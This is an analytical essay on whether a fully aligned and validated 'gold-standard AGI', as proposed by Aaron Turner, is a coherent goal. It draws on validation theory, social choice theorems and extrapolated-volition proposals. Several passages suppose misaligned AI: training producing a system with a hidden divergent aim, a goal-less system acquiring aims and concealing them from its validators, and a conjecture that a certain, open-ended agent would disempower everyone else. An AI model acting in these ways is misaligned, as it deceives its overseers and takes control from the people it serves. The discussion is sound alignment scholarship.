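# Gold-standard AGI: whether a fully aligned and fully validated system is a coherent goal, and what validating a superintelligence would require

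## What a gold-standard AGI is meant to be

A gold-standard AGI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that is as closely aligned with human interests, and as thoroughly validated, as a system can be. The independent researcher Aaron Turner (2025), in *TTQ*, made it the goal of a proposal for a superintelligent machine that would serve all of humanity. The idea combines two questions that AI safety researchers were asking long before it had this name: whether "as aligned as possible" describes one definite thing, and how people could establish that a machine more capable than themselves had achieved it.

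AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and people disagree about what that covers. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, some define it by benchmark scores, and others by a system's internal workings, its economic impact, or feel. A workable set of definitions came out of an April 2025 conference in Singapore, where more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed research priorities in AI safety. In *Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. They take this to imply that it is highly autonomous and could do most of the economically valuable work that people do remotely. They do not claim that their definitions are better than anyone else's, and they warn that other authors use the same terms differently.

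Superintelligence is a level of capability above AGI. Song and colleagues define it as an AI that can do any cognitive work far beyond the human level. *Research on Superalignment Should Advance Now* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that surpasses all humans across all domains, and calls the problem of aligning it with human values "superalignment". Under a looser definition, the system need only greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains. This definition is more convenient because a single odd weakness, such as being no better than people at judging whether a joke is funny, does not disqualify a system that would in practice be far more capable than its makers. Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AGI and superintelligence as regions of one continuum of machine intelligence, with a theoretical ideal called Universal AI at the far end. On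 that view, it would be hard to say exactly when a system crossed from one to the other.

The vocabulary for checking a system comes from systems engineering and is older than AI. A specification is an explicit statement of how a system should behave. Verification, which Song and colleagues summarize as "did I build the system right?", means giving reasons or guarantees that the system meets its specification. Validation, which they summarize as "did I build the right system?", means establishing that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the people they serve.

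Suppose a manufacturer specifies that a smoke alarm must sound within twenty seconds once the smoke in a test chamber passes a certain density, loudly enough to wake someone sleeping in the next room. Engineers test a thousand units and every one complies. A landlord then fits the alarms in small flats where the kitchen opens onto the bedroom. They go off whenever somebody makes toast, and within a month most of the tenants have taken the batteries out. The alarm passed verification because it met its specification. But it failed validation because the tenants needed a fire alarm they could live with, and the specification covered only smoke, speed and volume. More tests in the same chamber would not have revealed the fault, because it appeared only when the alarms were used in the flats.

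The landlord may still be satisfied if all he needed was a certificate for his insurer. Song and colleagues define validation by the needs of "the user, developer, or society". These needs can differ, so a system may be valid for one party and useless to another. For Turner, a gold-standard AGI has to serve all of humanity without favouring any subset of it.

Song and colleagues define alignment as creating or modifying an AI so that it has the intended behaviour, goals and values. They note that most current work concentrates on behaviour. Researchers commonly divide the problem into outer alignment, which is stating a goal that matches what people want, and inner alignment, which is building a system that pursues the stated goal and keeps doing so.

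The usual way of training chatbots shows how each can go wrong. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers optimise the system to score well with that second model. Jones (2026) pointed out in a Gresham College lecture that the system learns a statistical approximation of what people appear to prefer, rather than learning their values directly. If the raters tend to favour answers that sound confident, the approximation will favour confidence too, and the developers have an outer alignment problem, because the target itself is wrong. Even with a perfect target, they could have an inner alignment problem, because training might produce a system with some other aim that happened to earn high scores during training but diverges from the target once circumstances change.

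Outer alignment is therefore close to validating a specification, and inner alignment to verifying a system against it. The comparison is inexact because an engineer who verifies a smoke alarm shows how it behaves now and, at best, over its ten-year working life, whereas Turner wants an agent that pursues its goal forever.

### Turner's proposal

Turner began designing AI systems in the mid-1980s as a software engineer at Sinclair Research, a British home-computer company. He says he works outside the AI mainstream, and he has described his non-profit laboratory, BigMother.AI, as a one-man concern. His proposal is a self-published preprint. He posts successive drafts on Zenodo, an open repository that takes papers without peer review, and the June 2026 draft is version 225.

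It has had very little response. In August 2025 Turner posted a summary on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. At one point the post had three comments, one of them Turner's own, and none addressed the argument. One reader wrote that the abstract didn't convey enough of the paper's content for people to judge whether it was worth the effort, and had asked a chatbot for a summary instead. Turner answered that chatbots do not really understand what they read or write, and added his own overview. He also mentioned that, going by feedback, the full paper takes three to four days to study, which may explain the lack of response. That lack doesn't refute the claim, but it leaves readers with almost no expert assessment for or against it, so they have to judge the claim by its structure.

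Turner addresses outer alignment for a superintelligent system, and he starts by splitting the system into two parts. One part is a final goal, meaning a goal that the system pursues for its own sake and that its other goals serve. He names this goal TTQ, letters that he does not expand in the abstract. The other part is everything else: the knowledge, reasoning and skill of a superintelligence in which nobody has yet installed a final goal. Turner writes S⁻ for the goal-less system and S for the complete one, so that

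S = S⁻ + TTQ

TTQ will not work in just any machine, so Turner sets out requirements that S⁻ must meet, which he calls the Outer Alignment Precondition (OAP). His central claim is that if a goal-less superintelligence satisfies OAP, adding TTQ yields an agent that forever strives to maximise the net benefit of AGI for all humanity. He describes this result as implementation-neutral because it does not depend on the technology inside S⁻, which could be a neural network, a logic engine or a method not yet invented.

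The order of work comes from an analogy with hiring a babysitter, in which someone writes a mandate for a guardian who will look after a cherished beneficiary. The parents first write the instructions, then work out what properties a sitter needs to carry them out. For example, a sitter told to phone if the baby runs a fever must be able to read a thermometer, recognise a fever and use a phone. The parents then select a candidate and check that he or she has these properties. Finally, they pass on the instructions and go out for the evening.

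In Turner's scheme, building a superintelligence follows the same four steps. The designers formulate the final goal (TTQ), then work backwards from it to the required properties (OAP). Next they design, build and validate a goal-less system with those properties, and finally they plug in the goal.

AI companies now do more or less the reverse, training a capable model first and then pushing its behaviour towards what raters like. With Turner's order, engineers know before they start building what they will have to demonstrate, but the list of properties may describe something nobody can make. Turner concedes that OAP sets a deliberately high standard. To argue that it can be met, he outlines BigMom, a neurosymbolic design (one that combines neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning) that doesn't use a large language model. The outline is brief and sits in an appendix because he treats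 building the system as part of inner alignment, which is outside the paper's subject.

### What the goal asks for

Under TTQ, S must behave in the way maximally aligned with a "maximally fair aggregation" of the idealised preferences of all living and future humans.

The preferences are idealised, which Turner takes to mean actual, rational, well-informed and freely determined. If a man wants to put his savings into a fund without knowing that it is a fraud, his preference is not well-informed. If a woman backs a candidate because her employer threatened her, her preference is not freely determined. S would presumably have to disregard both preferences. It is less clear how "actual" fits with the other conditions. The man actually prefers the fund today, and his informed preference is one he would have but does not yet have. The goal therefore needs some account of why the informed preference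 is still his, rather than the machine's judgement of what he ought to want.

Turner's target here is quite different from that of the training method Jones describes. Raters reveal what they appear to prefer, while TTQ refers to what people would want under better conditions. That may be a better target, but it is much harder to check anything against. A rater can say which of two answers she likes, but nobody can simply report what they would want if they were fully informed and entirely rational. A person judging S's conduct would therefore first need to estimate those preferences, and if S is superintelligent, the best available estimate will probably come from S.

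The aggregation covers everyone, including people not yet born, who can't be asked what they want. It also has to be maximally fair, which assumes that one way of combining preferences is fairer than all the others, an assumption economists and philosophers have long disputed.

Turner claims that S "strives", meaning that it will try to the best of its ability, and that its ability is at least that of any human. This is a modest minimum compared with the superintelligence Song and colleagues describe, which works far beyond the human level. An agent that strives can still fail, as a conscientious doctor can lose patients, so one bad outcome would not show that S was misaligned. Nor would a run of good outcomes show that it was aligned, since even a careless doctor can have a good year. Validating S in Turner's sense requires finding out what S is trying to do, and a record of results is only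 indirect evidence of that.

### How the target has changed

In the October 2025 draft, *TTQ* (2025), and in the forum summary two months earlier, Turner described the imagined gold-standard system as maximally aligned, maximally validated and maximally superintelligent. The January 2026 draft, *TTQ* (2026), includes only the first two properties.

Turner doesn't explain the change in either abstract, but his notation may suggest why he made it. In the October version, the final goal belonged to an agent S, which was defined as superintelligent. In the January version, it belongs to an agent G, and Turner claims a solution "in the case that G is superintelligent". Superintelligence is now a condition of the case he tries to solve rather than part of the definition of the gold standard. A gold-standard AGI could therefore have roughly human abilities, which the October wording did not allow.

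Whatever the motive, the change made the target easier to defend. More capable systems are generally harder to check, so a designer trying to maximise both capability and validation would eventually have had to give up some of one for the other, and the definition didn't specify how much. And if intelligence lies on a continuum of the kind DeepMind's researchers describe, "maximally superintelligent" literally means a system towards the far end, well beyond what people need to receive the benefits Turner has in mind.

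The June 2026 version was retitled *Gold-Standard AGI* (2026). Turner keeps the two properties but now also claims to offer a complete, foundational and self-contained theory of AGI, which includes a continuous learning algorithm called UATL and culminates in the solution to outer alignment. The project has also become a series, and a fourth *Gold-Standard AGI* paper, on project management, appeared on the same day.

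His description of the difficulty has shifted as well. In October and January, he presented the result as reducing the "hard" problem of building a maximally aligned agentic superintelligence to the "much easier" problem of building a non-agentic superintelligence that complies with OAP. By June, he was calling the first problem "seemingly impossible" and the second still "much easier". The later draft therefore claims a larger reduction in difficulty, but the abstracts contain no new reason to think the argument achieves it.

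In another 2026 abstract, Turner envisages that his definitions of "practical-maximal-alignment" and "practical-maximal-validation" could form the basis of an international standard. Competent authorities would certify AGI systems against the standard, and only certified systems could lawfully operate within each authority's jurisdiction. He names the two definitions in the abstract but does not state them. The suggested standard does not appear in another of his 2026 abstracts or in the June version, so it is hard to tell how central it is to his plans.

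The word "practical" matters because an inspector cannot certify that no possible system would be better aligned than the one being tested. That would require comparing it with every possible system. A usable standard has to give the inspector a finite list of things to check and a point at which to stop. It also has to specify which systems the law covers, which is harder than it sounds. Burnell and Kelly (2026), of Google DeepMind, write in *Measuring progress toward AGI* that the field lacks empirical tools for evaluating general intelligence. The standard also faces a political difficulty. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that institutions need to be able to contest, certify and revise technological categories imported from elsewhere, and to do so with public accountability. A country might want to contest a single international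 definition of the gold standard drawn up by one researcher.

### Where the validation problem goes

Suppose Turner's conditional is true, and any goal-less superintelligence that satisfies OAP becomes maximally aligned once it receives TTQ. Before anyone installs that goal in a particular S⁻, the most important question is whether that S⁻ satisfies OAP, and the conditional does not help answer it. Turner has moved the validation problem from the finished agent to the unfinished one, which can be progress if the unfinished agent is easier to validate.

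If reviewers are certain of the conditional and 90 per cent confident that S⁻ satisfies OAP, the argument supports at most 90 per cent confidence in the finished system, however well Turner has designed the goal. The reviewers might also allow a 5 per cent chance of a mistake in the reasoning from OAP to the conclusion, and another 5 per cent chance that installing the goal goes wrong. In the worst case these doubts add up, and the argument guarantees only 80 per cent confidence, which is low for a machine that, in Turner's view, will decide the fate of humanity for all eternity.

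A conditional of this form can also be trivially true. Suppose the precondition is "S⁻ is such that adding TTQ gives a maximally aligned agent". The conditional then holds by definition, but it is useless because checking the precondition is the same job as checking the conclusion. OAP is a set of definite requirements and need not be empty in this way. But for the proposal to be valuable, the properties in OAP have to be strong enough to imply the conclusion and much easier to establish than the conclusion is. Strengthening these properties helps them imply the conclusion but tends to make them harder to establish.

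Turner argues that the remaining problem is easier because S⁻ has no final goal and is not agentic. Song and colleagues use "agentic" for a system that makes plans and acts on them to achieve goals with little human oversight. The builders of S⁻ also do not have to instil the right values, since these are added later in a single piece. One can add on Turner's behalf that a system with no aims of its own has no reason to deceive its testers, and that the testing happens before anything depends on the result, just as parents can turn away an applicant before leaving home. A designer who had to wait to validate S until it was pursuing its own goal would be in a much worse position.

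These are good reasons for preferring this order of work, but they may not justify "much easier". In computer science, reducing problem A to problem B means showing that anyone who can solve B can also solve A, so A is at most as hard as B plus the work of the reduction. Turner says he has already done that work by writing TTQ and OAP. If building an OAP-compliant S⁻ is much easier than people thought aligning a superintelligence would be, then aligning a superintelligence was never as hard as they thought. That may be true, or OAP may still contain the original difficulty, which the phrase "goal-less superintelligence" makes less visible.

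That phrase is itself open to challenge. In the forum thread *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, participants argue over whether a highly capable system could have no goals at all. They distinguish a system that works towards one fixed goal in every context from one that can work capably towards goals, but whose choice of goal, if any, depends on the context. One side holds that high capability implies only the second, flexible ability. The other replies that this flexibility is unstable because pressures during training and later activity push a system towards a fixed goal, so it will very likely end up with one, though nobody can say when.

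S⁻ has to be a system of the flexible kind. If it could not pursue goals, plugging in TTQ would achieve nothing. Its validators will also have to give it tasks in order to learn anything about it, and each task is a temporary goal. So if the pessimistic side of the exchange is right, S⁻ could acquire a lasting aim of its own while people are still building and testing it, and the validators would lose the advantage of examining a system with nothing to hide. OAP could include a requirement that rules this out, but someone would then have to show that a given machine meets it, which is very nearly the inner alignment problem again.

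Another difficulty with the babysitter analogy is that parents can select and validate a candidate because they are adults judging another adult. They know what an evasive answer sounds like, they can call the last family, and they have looked after the same child themselves. They are also checking on behalf of someone weaker. When the candidate is a superintelligence, humanity has to be both the parents and the child, and it is weaker than the candidate in both roles.

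Conitzer builds a different analogy around this imbalance, in which humans serve ants. He draws two possible lessons. Many proposed approaches to alignment may fall far short for a superintelligent system, or the people who pursue them may have in mind a situation where AI does not relate to us as we relate to ants. The babysitter analogy seems to fit the second case. Turner could fairly answer that he uses it to set the order of the steps, and that three of the four work however large the gap in ability. Ants could in principle write a mandate, derive requirements from it and hand it over, but they could not easily interview the human.

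A babysitter also cares, in an ordinary way, whether a child comes to harm, so parents can leave half a page of notes and rely on the sitter to fill the gaps. S⁻ by construction has no final goal, and so no such care. Whatever the sitter's good sense would supply has to come from TTQ or from S⁻'s understanding of what TTQ's writers meant. Turner evidently sees the issue, since he devotes part of the paper to how one cognitive system communicates with another, but it makes handing over the goal a more delicate step than "plugging in" suggests. The validators would have to show that S has taken up the intended goal and not a similar one, and that S still satisfies whatever they checked in S⁻ before the goal went in.

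Even if an S⁻ met every requirement and had the goal installed exactly as written, somebody would still have to establish that TTQ is the right specification, the test that the smoke alarm failed. Turner's answer relies on two superlatives, maximal alignment and maximal fairness. If several different systems fit those descriptions equally well, or if none did, reviewers might verify S perfectly and still have no grounds for calling it the gold standard.

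## Whether "maximally aligned" names one target

"Maximally aligned" picks out one definite thing only if four claims are true. There must be something for a system to be aligned with, such as a set of values or preferences. If these differ between people, there must be a way to combine them. The combined version must rank all possible systems, so that of any two, either one is better aligned or they are exactly equal. And the ranking must have a top. If all four claims are true, a best-aligned system is possible in principle, even if nobody could build or recognise it. Turner takes all four for granted in setting TTQ as a goal.

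The claims about ranking are the easiest to examine because they need no particular view about ethics.

### Maximal and greatest options

An option is greatest, or best, if it is at least as good as every other option. It is maximal if no other option is better. The two come to the same thing when every pair of options has a definite comparison, but they come apart when some pairs do not. The economist Amartya Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, gave a practical reason for taking such gaps seriously, which is that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. Gray, in *Optimization and Maximization*, a set of lecture slides on Sen's theory, writes the definition of the maximal options in a set S as

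M(S, ≻) = {x ∈ S | for all y ∈ S: y ⊁ x}

In words, x is maximal if nothing in the set is strictly better than x.

Suppose inspectors score three AI systems out of ten on two aims: protecting people from harm and leaving them free to run their own lives. System P scores 9 for protection and 4 for freedom, Q scores 5 and 8, and R scores 4 and 3. The inspectors can reject R because P and Q both score higher on both aims. They can't choose between P and Q this way, because each scores higher on one aim. If "better aligned" means at least as good on both aims and better on at least one, then P and Q are both maximal, meaning that no system is better aligned than either of them, but there is no greatest system, meaning one that is better aligned than all the others.

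The inspectors could rank the systems by weighting the two aims. If protection gets weight w and freedom gets the rest, P scores 9w + 4(1 − w) and Q scores 5w + 8(1 − w), and the scores are equal when w is one half. An inspector who gives protection 51 per cent of the weight will therefore certify P, while a colleague who gives it 49 per cent will certify Q, even if they agree on every fact about both systems. Calling either system the better aligned one assumes that some weight is correct, and further testing of P and Q can't show what that weight is.

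Being unable to rank P and Q is different from judging them tied. In an example from Gray's slides, the options are saving a human life, winning a cash prize, and winning a slightly larger cash prize. Someone might be unable to rank saving the life against either prize but be quite sure that the larger prize is better than the smaller one. If saving the life and winning the smaller prize were tied, winning the larger prize would be better than saving the life, but hardly anyone who hesitated over the original choice would be persuaded by a little more money. By Sen's definition, saving the life and winning the larger prize are both maximal, and no option is best. Similarly, an inspector who can't rank P against Q probably still won't be able to after P's score for freedom rises from 4 to 4.1.

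Whether the ranking has a top depends on which systems are in it, so "maximally aligned" means little until someone specifies them. Any finite set has at least one maximal option, as long as "better than" never runs in a circle. An infinite set may have none, just as there is no largest number below ten. Perhaps every conceivable system could be improved by giving it a little more time to think about each decision, in which case none is maximally aligned. Considering only the programs that fit on a particular computer avoids this problem, since there are finitely many of them, but the top of the ranking may then change when a bigger computer makes room for more programs.

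### Combining many people's preferences

In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) observed that most technical discussion of alignment concerns aligning one agent with one person. They argued that researchers also need to consider how to align systems with many people who hold different views. This is harder because even when each person's preferences are consistent, combining them can produce inconsistent group preferences.

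Suppose a farmer, a tenant and an engineer must decide whether a water company should spend a surplus on building a reservoir, mending the pipes or cutting bills. The farmer ranks the options reservoir, pipes, bills. The tenant ranks them bills, reservoir, pipes, and the engineer ranks them pipes, bills, reservoir. If they vote on two options at a time, the farmer and the tenant choose the reservoir over the pipes, and the farmer and the engineer choose the pipes over lower bills. But the tenant and the engineer choose lower bills over the reservoir, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

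This is a worse problem for finding a maximum than the one with P and Q, which were at least maximal because no system could beat either of them. Here every option loses to another by two votes to one, so none is maximal. A machine that always did what the majority preferred could therefore keep changing the company's plans forever.

Alternatives to majority voting have limits too. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into a complete and consistent ranking for the group. He proved that no such rule for a finite group can meet four conditions at once. The rule should work whatever rankings people have. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Finally, there should be no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences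 always become the group's.

A defender of fair aggregation can question whether the rule has to work for every possible set of rankings. If rational and well-informed people came to think alike in certain ways, the troublesome combinations of rankings might never arise. For example, cycles cannot occur if an odd number of voters all place the options along one line, such as from cheap to expensive, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Turner's idealised preferences might fit this pattern, but that is an empirical question about people under conditions nobody has observed.

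The more common reply is that rankings leave out too much information. Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) suggested that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems because it results from constraints they can avoid. He named two: that one person's preferences cannot be compared with another's, and that people must have no incentive to vote dishonestly. Dishonest voting is more properly the concern of a related theorem, but he is right about comparison. Arrow's rules use only the fact that the tenant prefers lower bills to a reservoir, not how strong that preference is.

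To supply the missing information, one can give each person a cardinal utility, a number for each option such that the gaps between numbers mean something. Gambles are the standard way of finding these numbers. The farmer gives the reservoir 10 and lower bills 0. If he would be equally happy with mended pipes for certain or with an 80 per cent chance of the reservoir and a 20 per cent chance of lower bills, the pipes get 8. Doing the same for the others might give:

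| | Reservoir | Pipes | Lower bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Tenant | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Engineer | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 13 | 18 | 15 |

The cycle is gone, and the company should mend the pipes. A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 gives a deeper reason for adding the numbers up. Suppose that each person's preferences over gambles, and the group's, obey the usual axioms of rational choice, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

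The theorem doesn't provide the weights, and they can change which option wins. If we double all the tenant's numbers, they still describe the same choices among gambles, because those depend only on the proportions between the gaps. But the totals become 16 for the reservoir, 18 for the pipes and 25 for lower bills, so the company should now cut bills. Scoring everybody from 0 to 10 also sets the weights, though implicitly. It treats the gap between best and worst as equally important for each person, when the tenant may be facing disconnection and the farmer may only be mildly annoyed.

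So the reply avoids Arrow's theorem only by assuming that there is a fact, or at least a defensible convention, about how much one person's gain counts against another's loss. It also assumes that everyone has consistent preferences and agrees on the odds of each gamble. Turner's requirement that preferences be rational and well-informed helps here, since real people's preferences often are neither. The economist Peter Diamond raised another problem, about fairness, in 1967. If two patients would benefit equally from one kidney, the sum of benefits is the same whether a doctor gives it to one of them outright or tosses a coin, yet many people think the coin toss is fairer. Someone who wants a *maximally fair* aggregation may therefore have to reject one of the axioms the aggregation relies on.

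### People whose existence depends on the choice

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes a fixed list of people, while TTQ covers future humans as well as living ones. A superintelligence that influenced housing, medicine or migration would affect who met whom and which children were born. It couldn't look up the preferences of everyone who will ever live before deciding what to do, because who will live depends on the decision. One policy might lead to nine billion people in 2200 and another to twelve billion mostly different people, and each population might be glad that its policy was chosen.

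Even if we knew how well everyone's life would go in each possible future, it would be hard to say which future is better. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that plausible principles for comparing futures conflict, and Eckersley applied these theorems to AI. One theorem uses four principles, and an example with invented numbers shows how they conflict.

A population starts with a thousand very happy people, each at welfare level 100. The first change raises them all to 101 and adds a million people at level 1, whose lives are barely worth living. One principle implies that this can't make things worse, because the original people all gain and the newcomers have lives worth having. The second change brings everyone to level 2. A principle about inequality implies that the result is at least as good, provided the added group was large enough. The third change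 raises everyone to level 3, which is clearly an improvement. The last principle, about quality of life, implies that some very happy population is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members have very low positive welfare. If the original thousand are such a population, they are at least as good as the larger population at level 3. But the first two changes made things no worse and the third made them better, so the larger population must also be better than the original thousand, which is a contradiction.

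No complete ranking of these four populations can respect all four principles. A system that learns its ranking from people faces the same problem. Eckersley pointed out that human supervisors who compare outcomes two at a time will reproduce the conflict in their answers, so a system that turns those answers into a complete ranking will have to overrule some of them. He was also sceptical about finding an exchange rate between total and average welfare. A rate that seemed sensible today could become absurd if some technology allowed a far larger population, because the total would grow until the average hardly counted.

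Eckersley himself proposed giving up complete certainty about which outcomes are better. A system could leave some comparisons undecided. He proved that at least two of the comparisons in such a circle must then be undecided. If only one were undecided, the others would form a chain that settled it the wrong way. Alternatively, the system could use probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance that one outcome is better than another. Every complete ranking breaks at least one link in the circle, so the probabilities of breaking each link must add up to at least 100 per cent. In a circle with n links, they can't all be below 1/n. In the example above, at least one of the four principles must have at least a 25 per cent chance of giving the wrong answer.

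These results leave open whether there is a best future, and so a best-aligned system. Eckersley noted that his probabilities make sense if there is a correct complete ranking and nobody knows what it is. Some philosophers accept that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a small and very happy one, so they consider the principle about quality of life false. The theorem does rule out a ranking that agrees with everything most people find obvious. Turner could therefore keep his maximum, but its supporters would have to tell people which of their convictions the system would disregard. Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible for a system's designers to make that choice when there is so little agreement.

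He also conjectured that a powerful agent with a mathematically certain and open-ended objective will, in almost all cases, try to disempower everyone else, because others might get in its way. He offered no proof, and he made an exception for objectives finely tuned to preserve other agents. TTQ might be such an objective if people's idealised preferences include keeping control of their own lives. But if the conjecture is right, a system certain it had found the greatest option would be more dangerous than one that remained unsure.

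### What people would want on reflection

The idea of aligning a machine with idealised preferences is much older than Turner's proposal. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a superintelligence should initially be guided by what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. In his simple opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Most people would agree that Fred in some sense wants box B, because learning where the diamond is would change his mind, and he would be grateful to know.

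In other cases the idealised Fred is much further from the real one. Yudkowsky imagined a hunter-gatherer Fred who had never heard of AI, and asked what he would want a superintelligence's code to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and Yudkowsky accepted that different possible futures of Fred would probably write different AIs. He named three things that can go wrong. *Spread* means that a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, *muddle* means that they contradict one another, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

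Spread is a problem for anyone who wants a single target. Suppose a young woman has to decide whether to take over the family farm. A year in a religious community might lead her to value duty and continuity and take the farm, while a year at a university in a large city might lead her to value independence and sell it. She would be better informed after either year, and might later endorse whichever route she had taken. So "what she would want if she knew more" has two answers. A machine could choose between them only by relying on a prior view about which kind of experience makes people wiser, and that view would do much to settle a question that her preferences were supposed to settle.

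The same thing can happen to the procedure as a whole. Yudkowsky wanted the first version to ask what method of extrapolation people would prefer, and then replace itself with that method. He admitted that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different end points, each optimal by its own standard. He didn't mind much, as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live. That was reasonable, since he wanted a good outcome and was content with a satisfactory starting point. But several systems could then each count as maximally aligned, so it would be an odd attitude for someone who wanted a single maximally aligned system.

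Yudkowsky proposed that when people disagree, the system should act only where their extrapolated wishes cohere. If those wishes are too chaotic, it should leave the problem pending rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. He also thought it should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific. This would allow quite a lot, including stopping anyone from turning the solar system into paperclips. Presumably nobody, even someone who has never heard of a paperclip, would want that however they reflected on it.

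If we act only on agreement, one outcome counts as better than another only when all the idealised rankings place it higher, and every other comparison is left undecided. The resulting ranking can't be circular, so it avoids the water company's problem, but it may leave an enormous number of maximal options, because a single dissenter can block a comparison. Yudkowsky didn't require unanimity. In his account, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. That is more workable, but it requires comparing the strength of different people's wishes, which Harsanyi's approach also assumed was possible. Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky reconsidered these rules of influence and decided that they might not belong in the initial design.

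A system may have to act while people's considered wishes still disagree, since, as Sen observed, choices may be unavoidable. Suppose a system controls the gates of a dam during a flood. Opening them will drown a village's fields, but keeping them closed risks a dam failure that would flood a town. The system can't stay out of the matter, because leaving the gates closed is one of the two options. Eckersley listed other ways to proceed when a comparison is undecided, including asking a human, choosing at random and doing more research, but thought none of them was ideal. A young system still in the laboratory can safely stop and wait for its programmers, but Turner's system would face choices like this one every day once it was at work in the world.

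### Whether there is anything to align with

All of this assumes that people start with values worth extrapolating and combining. Ali Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, denied it. He thought "alignment" was not quite the right word for making AGI safe, because it implies that there is something to align with, and nobody can rigorously define a unique set of values or preferences. Human cultures and ideologies differ too much, and even one person's values are too vague to cover every situation a machine might face. He thought a universally aligned AGI was no more realistic than a universally aligned human being, and that the best a machine could have was a personal code of ethics, which it would apply to everything it did and which some people would still reject.

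Minai argues persuasively that present methods are far from a precise target. But something can exist before people can define it rigorously, as temperature did when they could judge it only by how warm things felt. His comparison with human beings has a similar limitation. No one has ever pleased everybody, but that doesn't rule out one person coming closer than anyone else. To conclude that there is no target, he would need to show that people would still disagree even if they had all the relevant facts and had thought about them properly.

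Moral realists believe moral disagreements would not have to remain, because they hold that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them. On this view, two cultures that disagree about the treatment of animals are like two astronomers who disagree about the age of a star, and their disagreement doesn't show that there is no answer. Gabriel and Ghazavi noted that most metaethical views allow for moral error, though some, including certain forms of error theory, dispute it. They also raised the possibility that an entire society might be mistaken, which makes sense only if there is something to be mistaken about, and asked how it could discover its blind spots before building them into AI.

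If moral realism is true, there is something to align with, but the other three claims remain open to challenge. The moral truth might contain gaps. A realist can hold that liberty and security are both valuable and that no fact settles how much of one is worth a given amount of the other. P and Q would then both be maximal, and even an omniscient judge could not rank them. Realism would also make moral truth the target, whereas Turner's TTQ refers to what people would prefer. If moral truth doesn't depend on preferences, even a perfectly fair aggregation of idealised preferences might be wrong. The two targets would coincide if everyone who reflected properly arrived at the truth. Yudkowsky allowed for this, since the extrapolation should include any argument that every open-minded human would accept, but he thought it quite unlikely that everyone would converge on one grand theory.

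Nobody has settled these questions, and a person building a superintelligence can't wait for philosophers to do so. It is enough here that "maximally aligned" needs a complete ranking, and that granting preferences, realism or impartial aggregation does not guarantee one.

### Readings that survive

The most literal of the weaker readings takes "maximal" in Sen's sense, so that a system qualifies if no available system is better aligned. This is coherent as long as the comparison covers a finite set of systems and has no cycles. Usually more than one system qualifies, so two laboratories might each build a maximally aligned AGI and find that the two behaved quite differently. Knowing that a system is maximal also doesn't tell people whether they would want to live with it. A system that scored 10 for protection and 0 for freedom, because it kept everyone locked indoors, would be maximal if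 every other available system protected people less.

A minimum standard on each aim would exclude that system. Minai's "bounded alignment" is such a standard. It requires the agent's behaviour to be almost always acceptable, though not necessarily optimal, to almost everyone it affects. The acceptable systems don't have to be ranked, and none has to be the best. Someone must still decide what counts as acceptable and how many people "almost everyone" leaves out, but legislators and regulators are used to answering such questions. The two readings can also be combined by looking, among the systems that meet the minimum, for those that no other beats.

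"Maximally aligned" could name a single system if people agreed on a procedure for ranking systems. They would have to agree on whose preferences count, how to compare the strength of those preferences, what to do about future generations and which method of reflection to use. The maximally aligned system would then be the one ranked highest. Yudkowsky gave a reason to think that even bitter opponents might agree on more of this procedure than one would expect. He asked what advice Islamist terrorists would give to an atheist who was programming a superintelligence and sincerely didn't want to ruin the future. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. They might tell him not to trust his present opinions and to include the whole world when extrapolating what people would want, and he could give them the same advice.

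But people would be choosing such a procedure rather than discovering it, and a different choice could produce a different winner, as doubling the tenant's numbers did. A gold standard of this kind would therefore be relative to the procedure behind it. Turner's conditional would then need a TTQ that specified the procedure, including its weights, before anyone could begin to check whether a machine was aligned with it.

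## Whether a perfect reference is needed to judge real systems

Even if people never agree on how to rank every possible AI system, they will still have to decide which real ones to build and release. An imaginary perfect system could help them either as a goal, so that developers know which way to improve their designs, or as a standard against which inspectors measure a particular system. An ideal can be useful for one of these purposes and useless for the other. For example, the metal cylinder that used to define the kilogram was an excellent standard for weighing luggage, but it was no help in designing a better suitcase.

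### Ranking imperfect options

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about justice. Many follow John Rawls in first asking what a perfectly just society would be like. Sen argued in *What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?* (2006, reprinted in Goodin and Pettit's *Contemporary Political Philosophy*, 2019) that the answer is neither sufficient nor necessary for comparing the societies people might actually live in.

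A perfect reference isn't sufficient because knowing which option is best doesn't tell us how to rank the others. If a woman thinks the Mona Lisa is the best picture in the world, we still don't know whether she prefers Van Gogh to Gauguin. Ranking imperfect societies by their distance from the perfect one doesn't avoid the problem, because, as Sen pointed out, they can depart from it in different respects, and someone has to decide how much each departure counts. Similarly, knowing that a perfect system would score 10 for both protection and freedom wouldn't tell the inspectors in the earlier example whether system P or system Q was closer to it.

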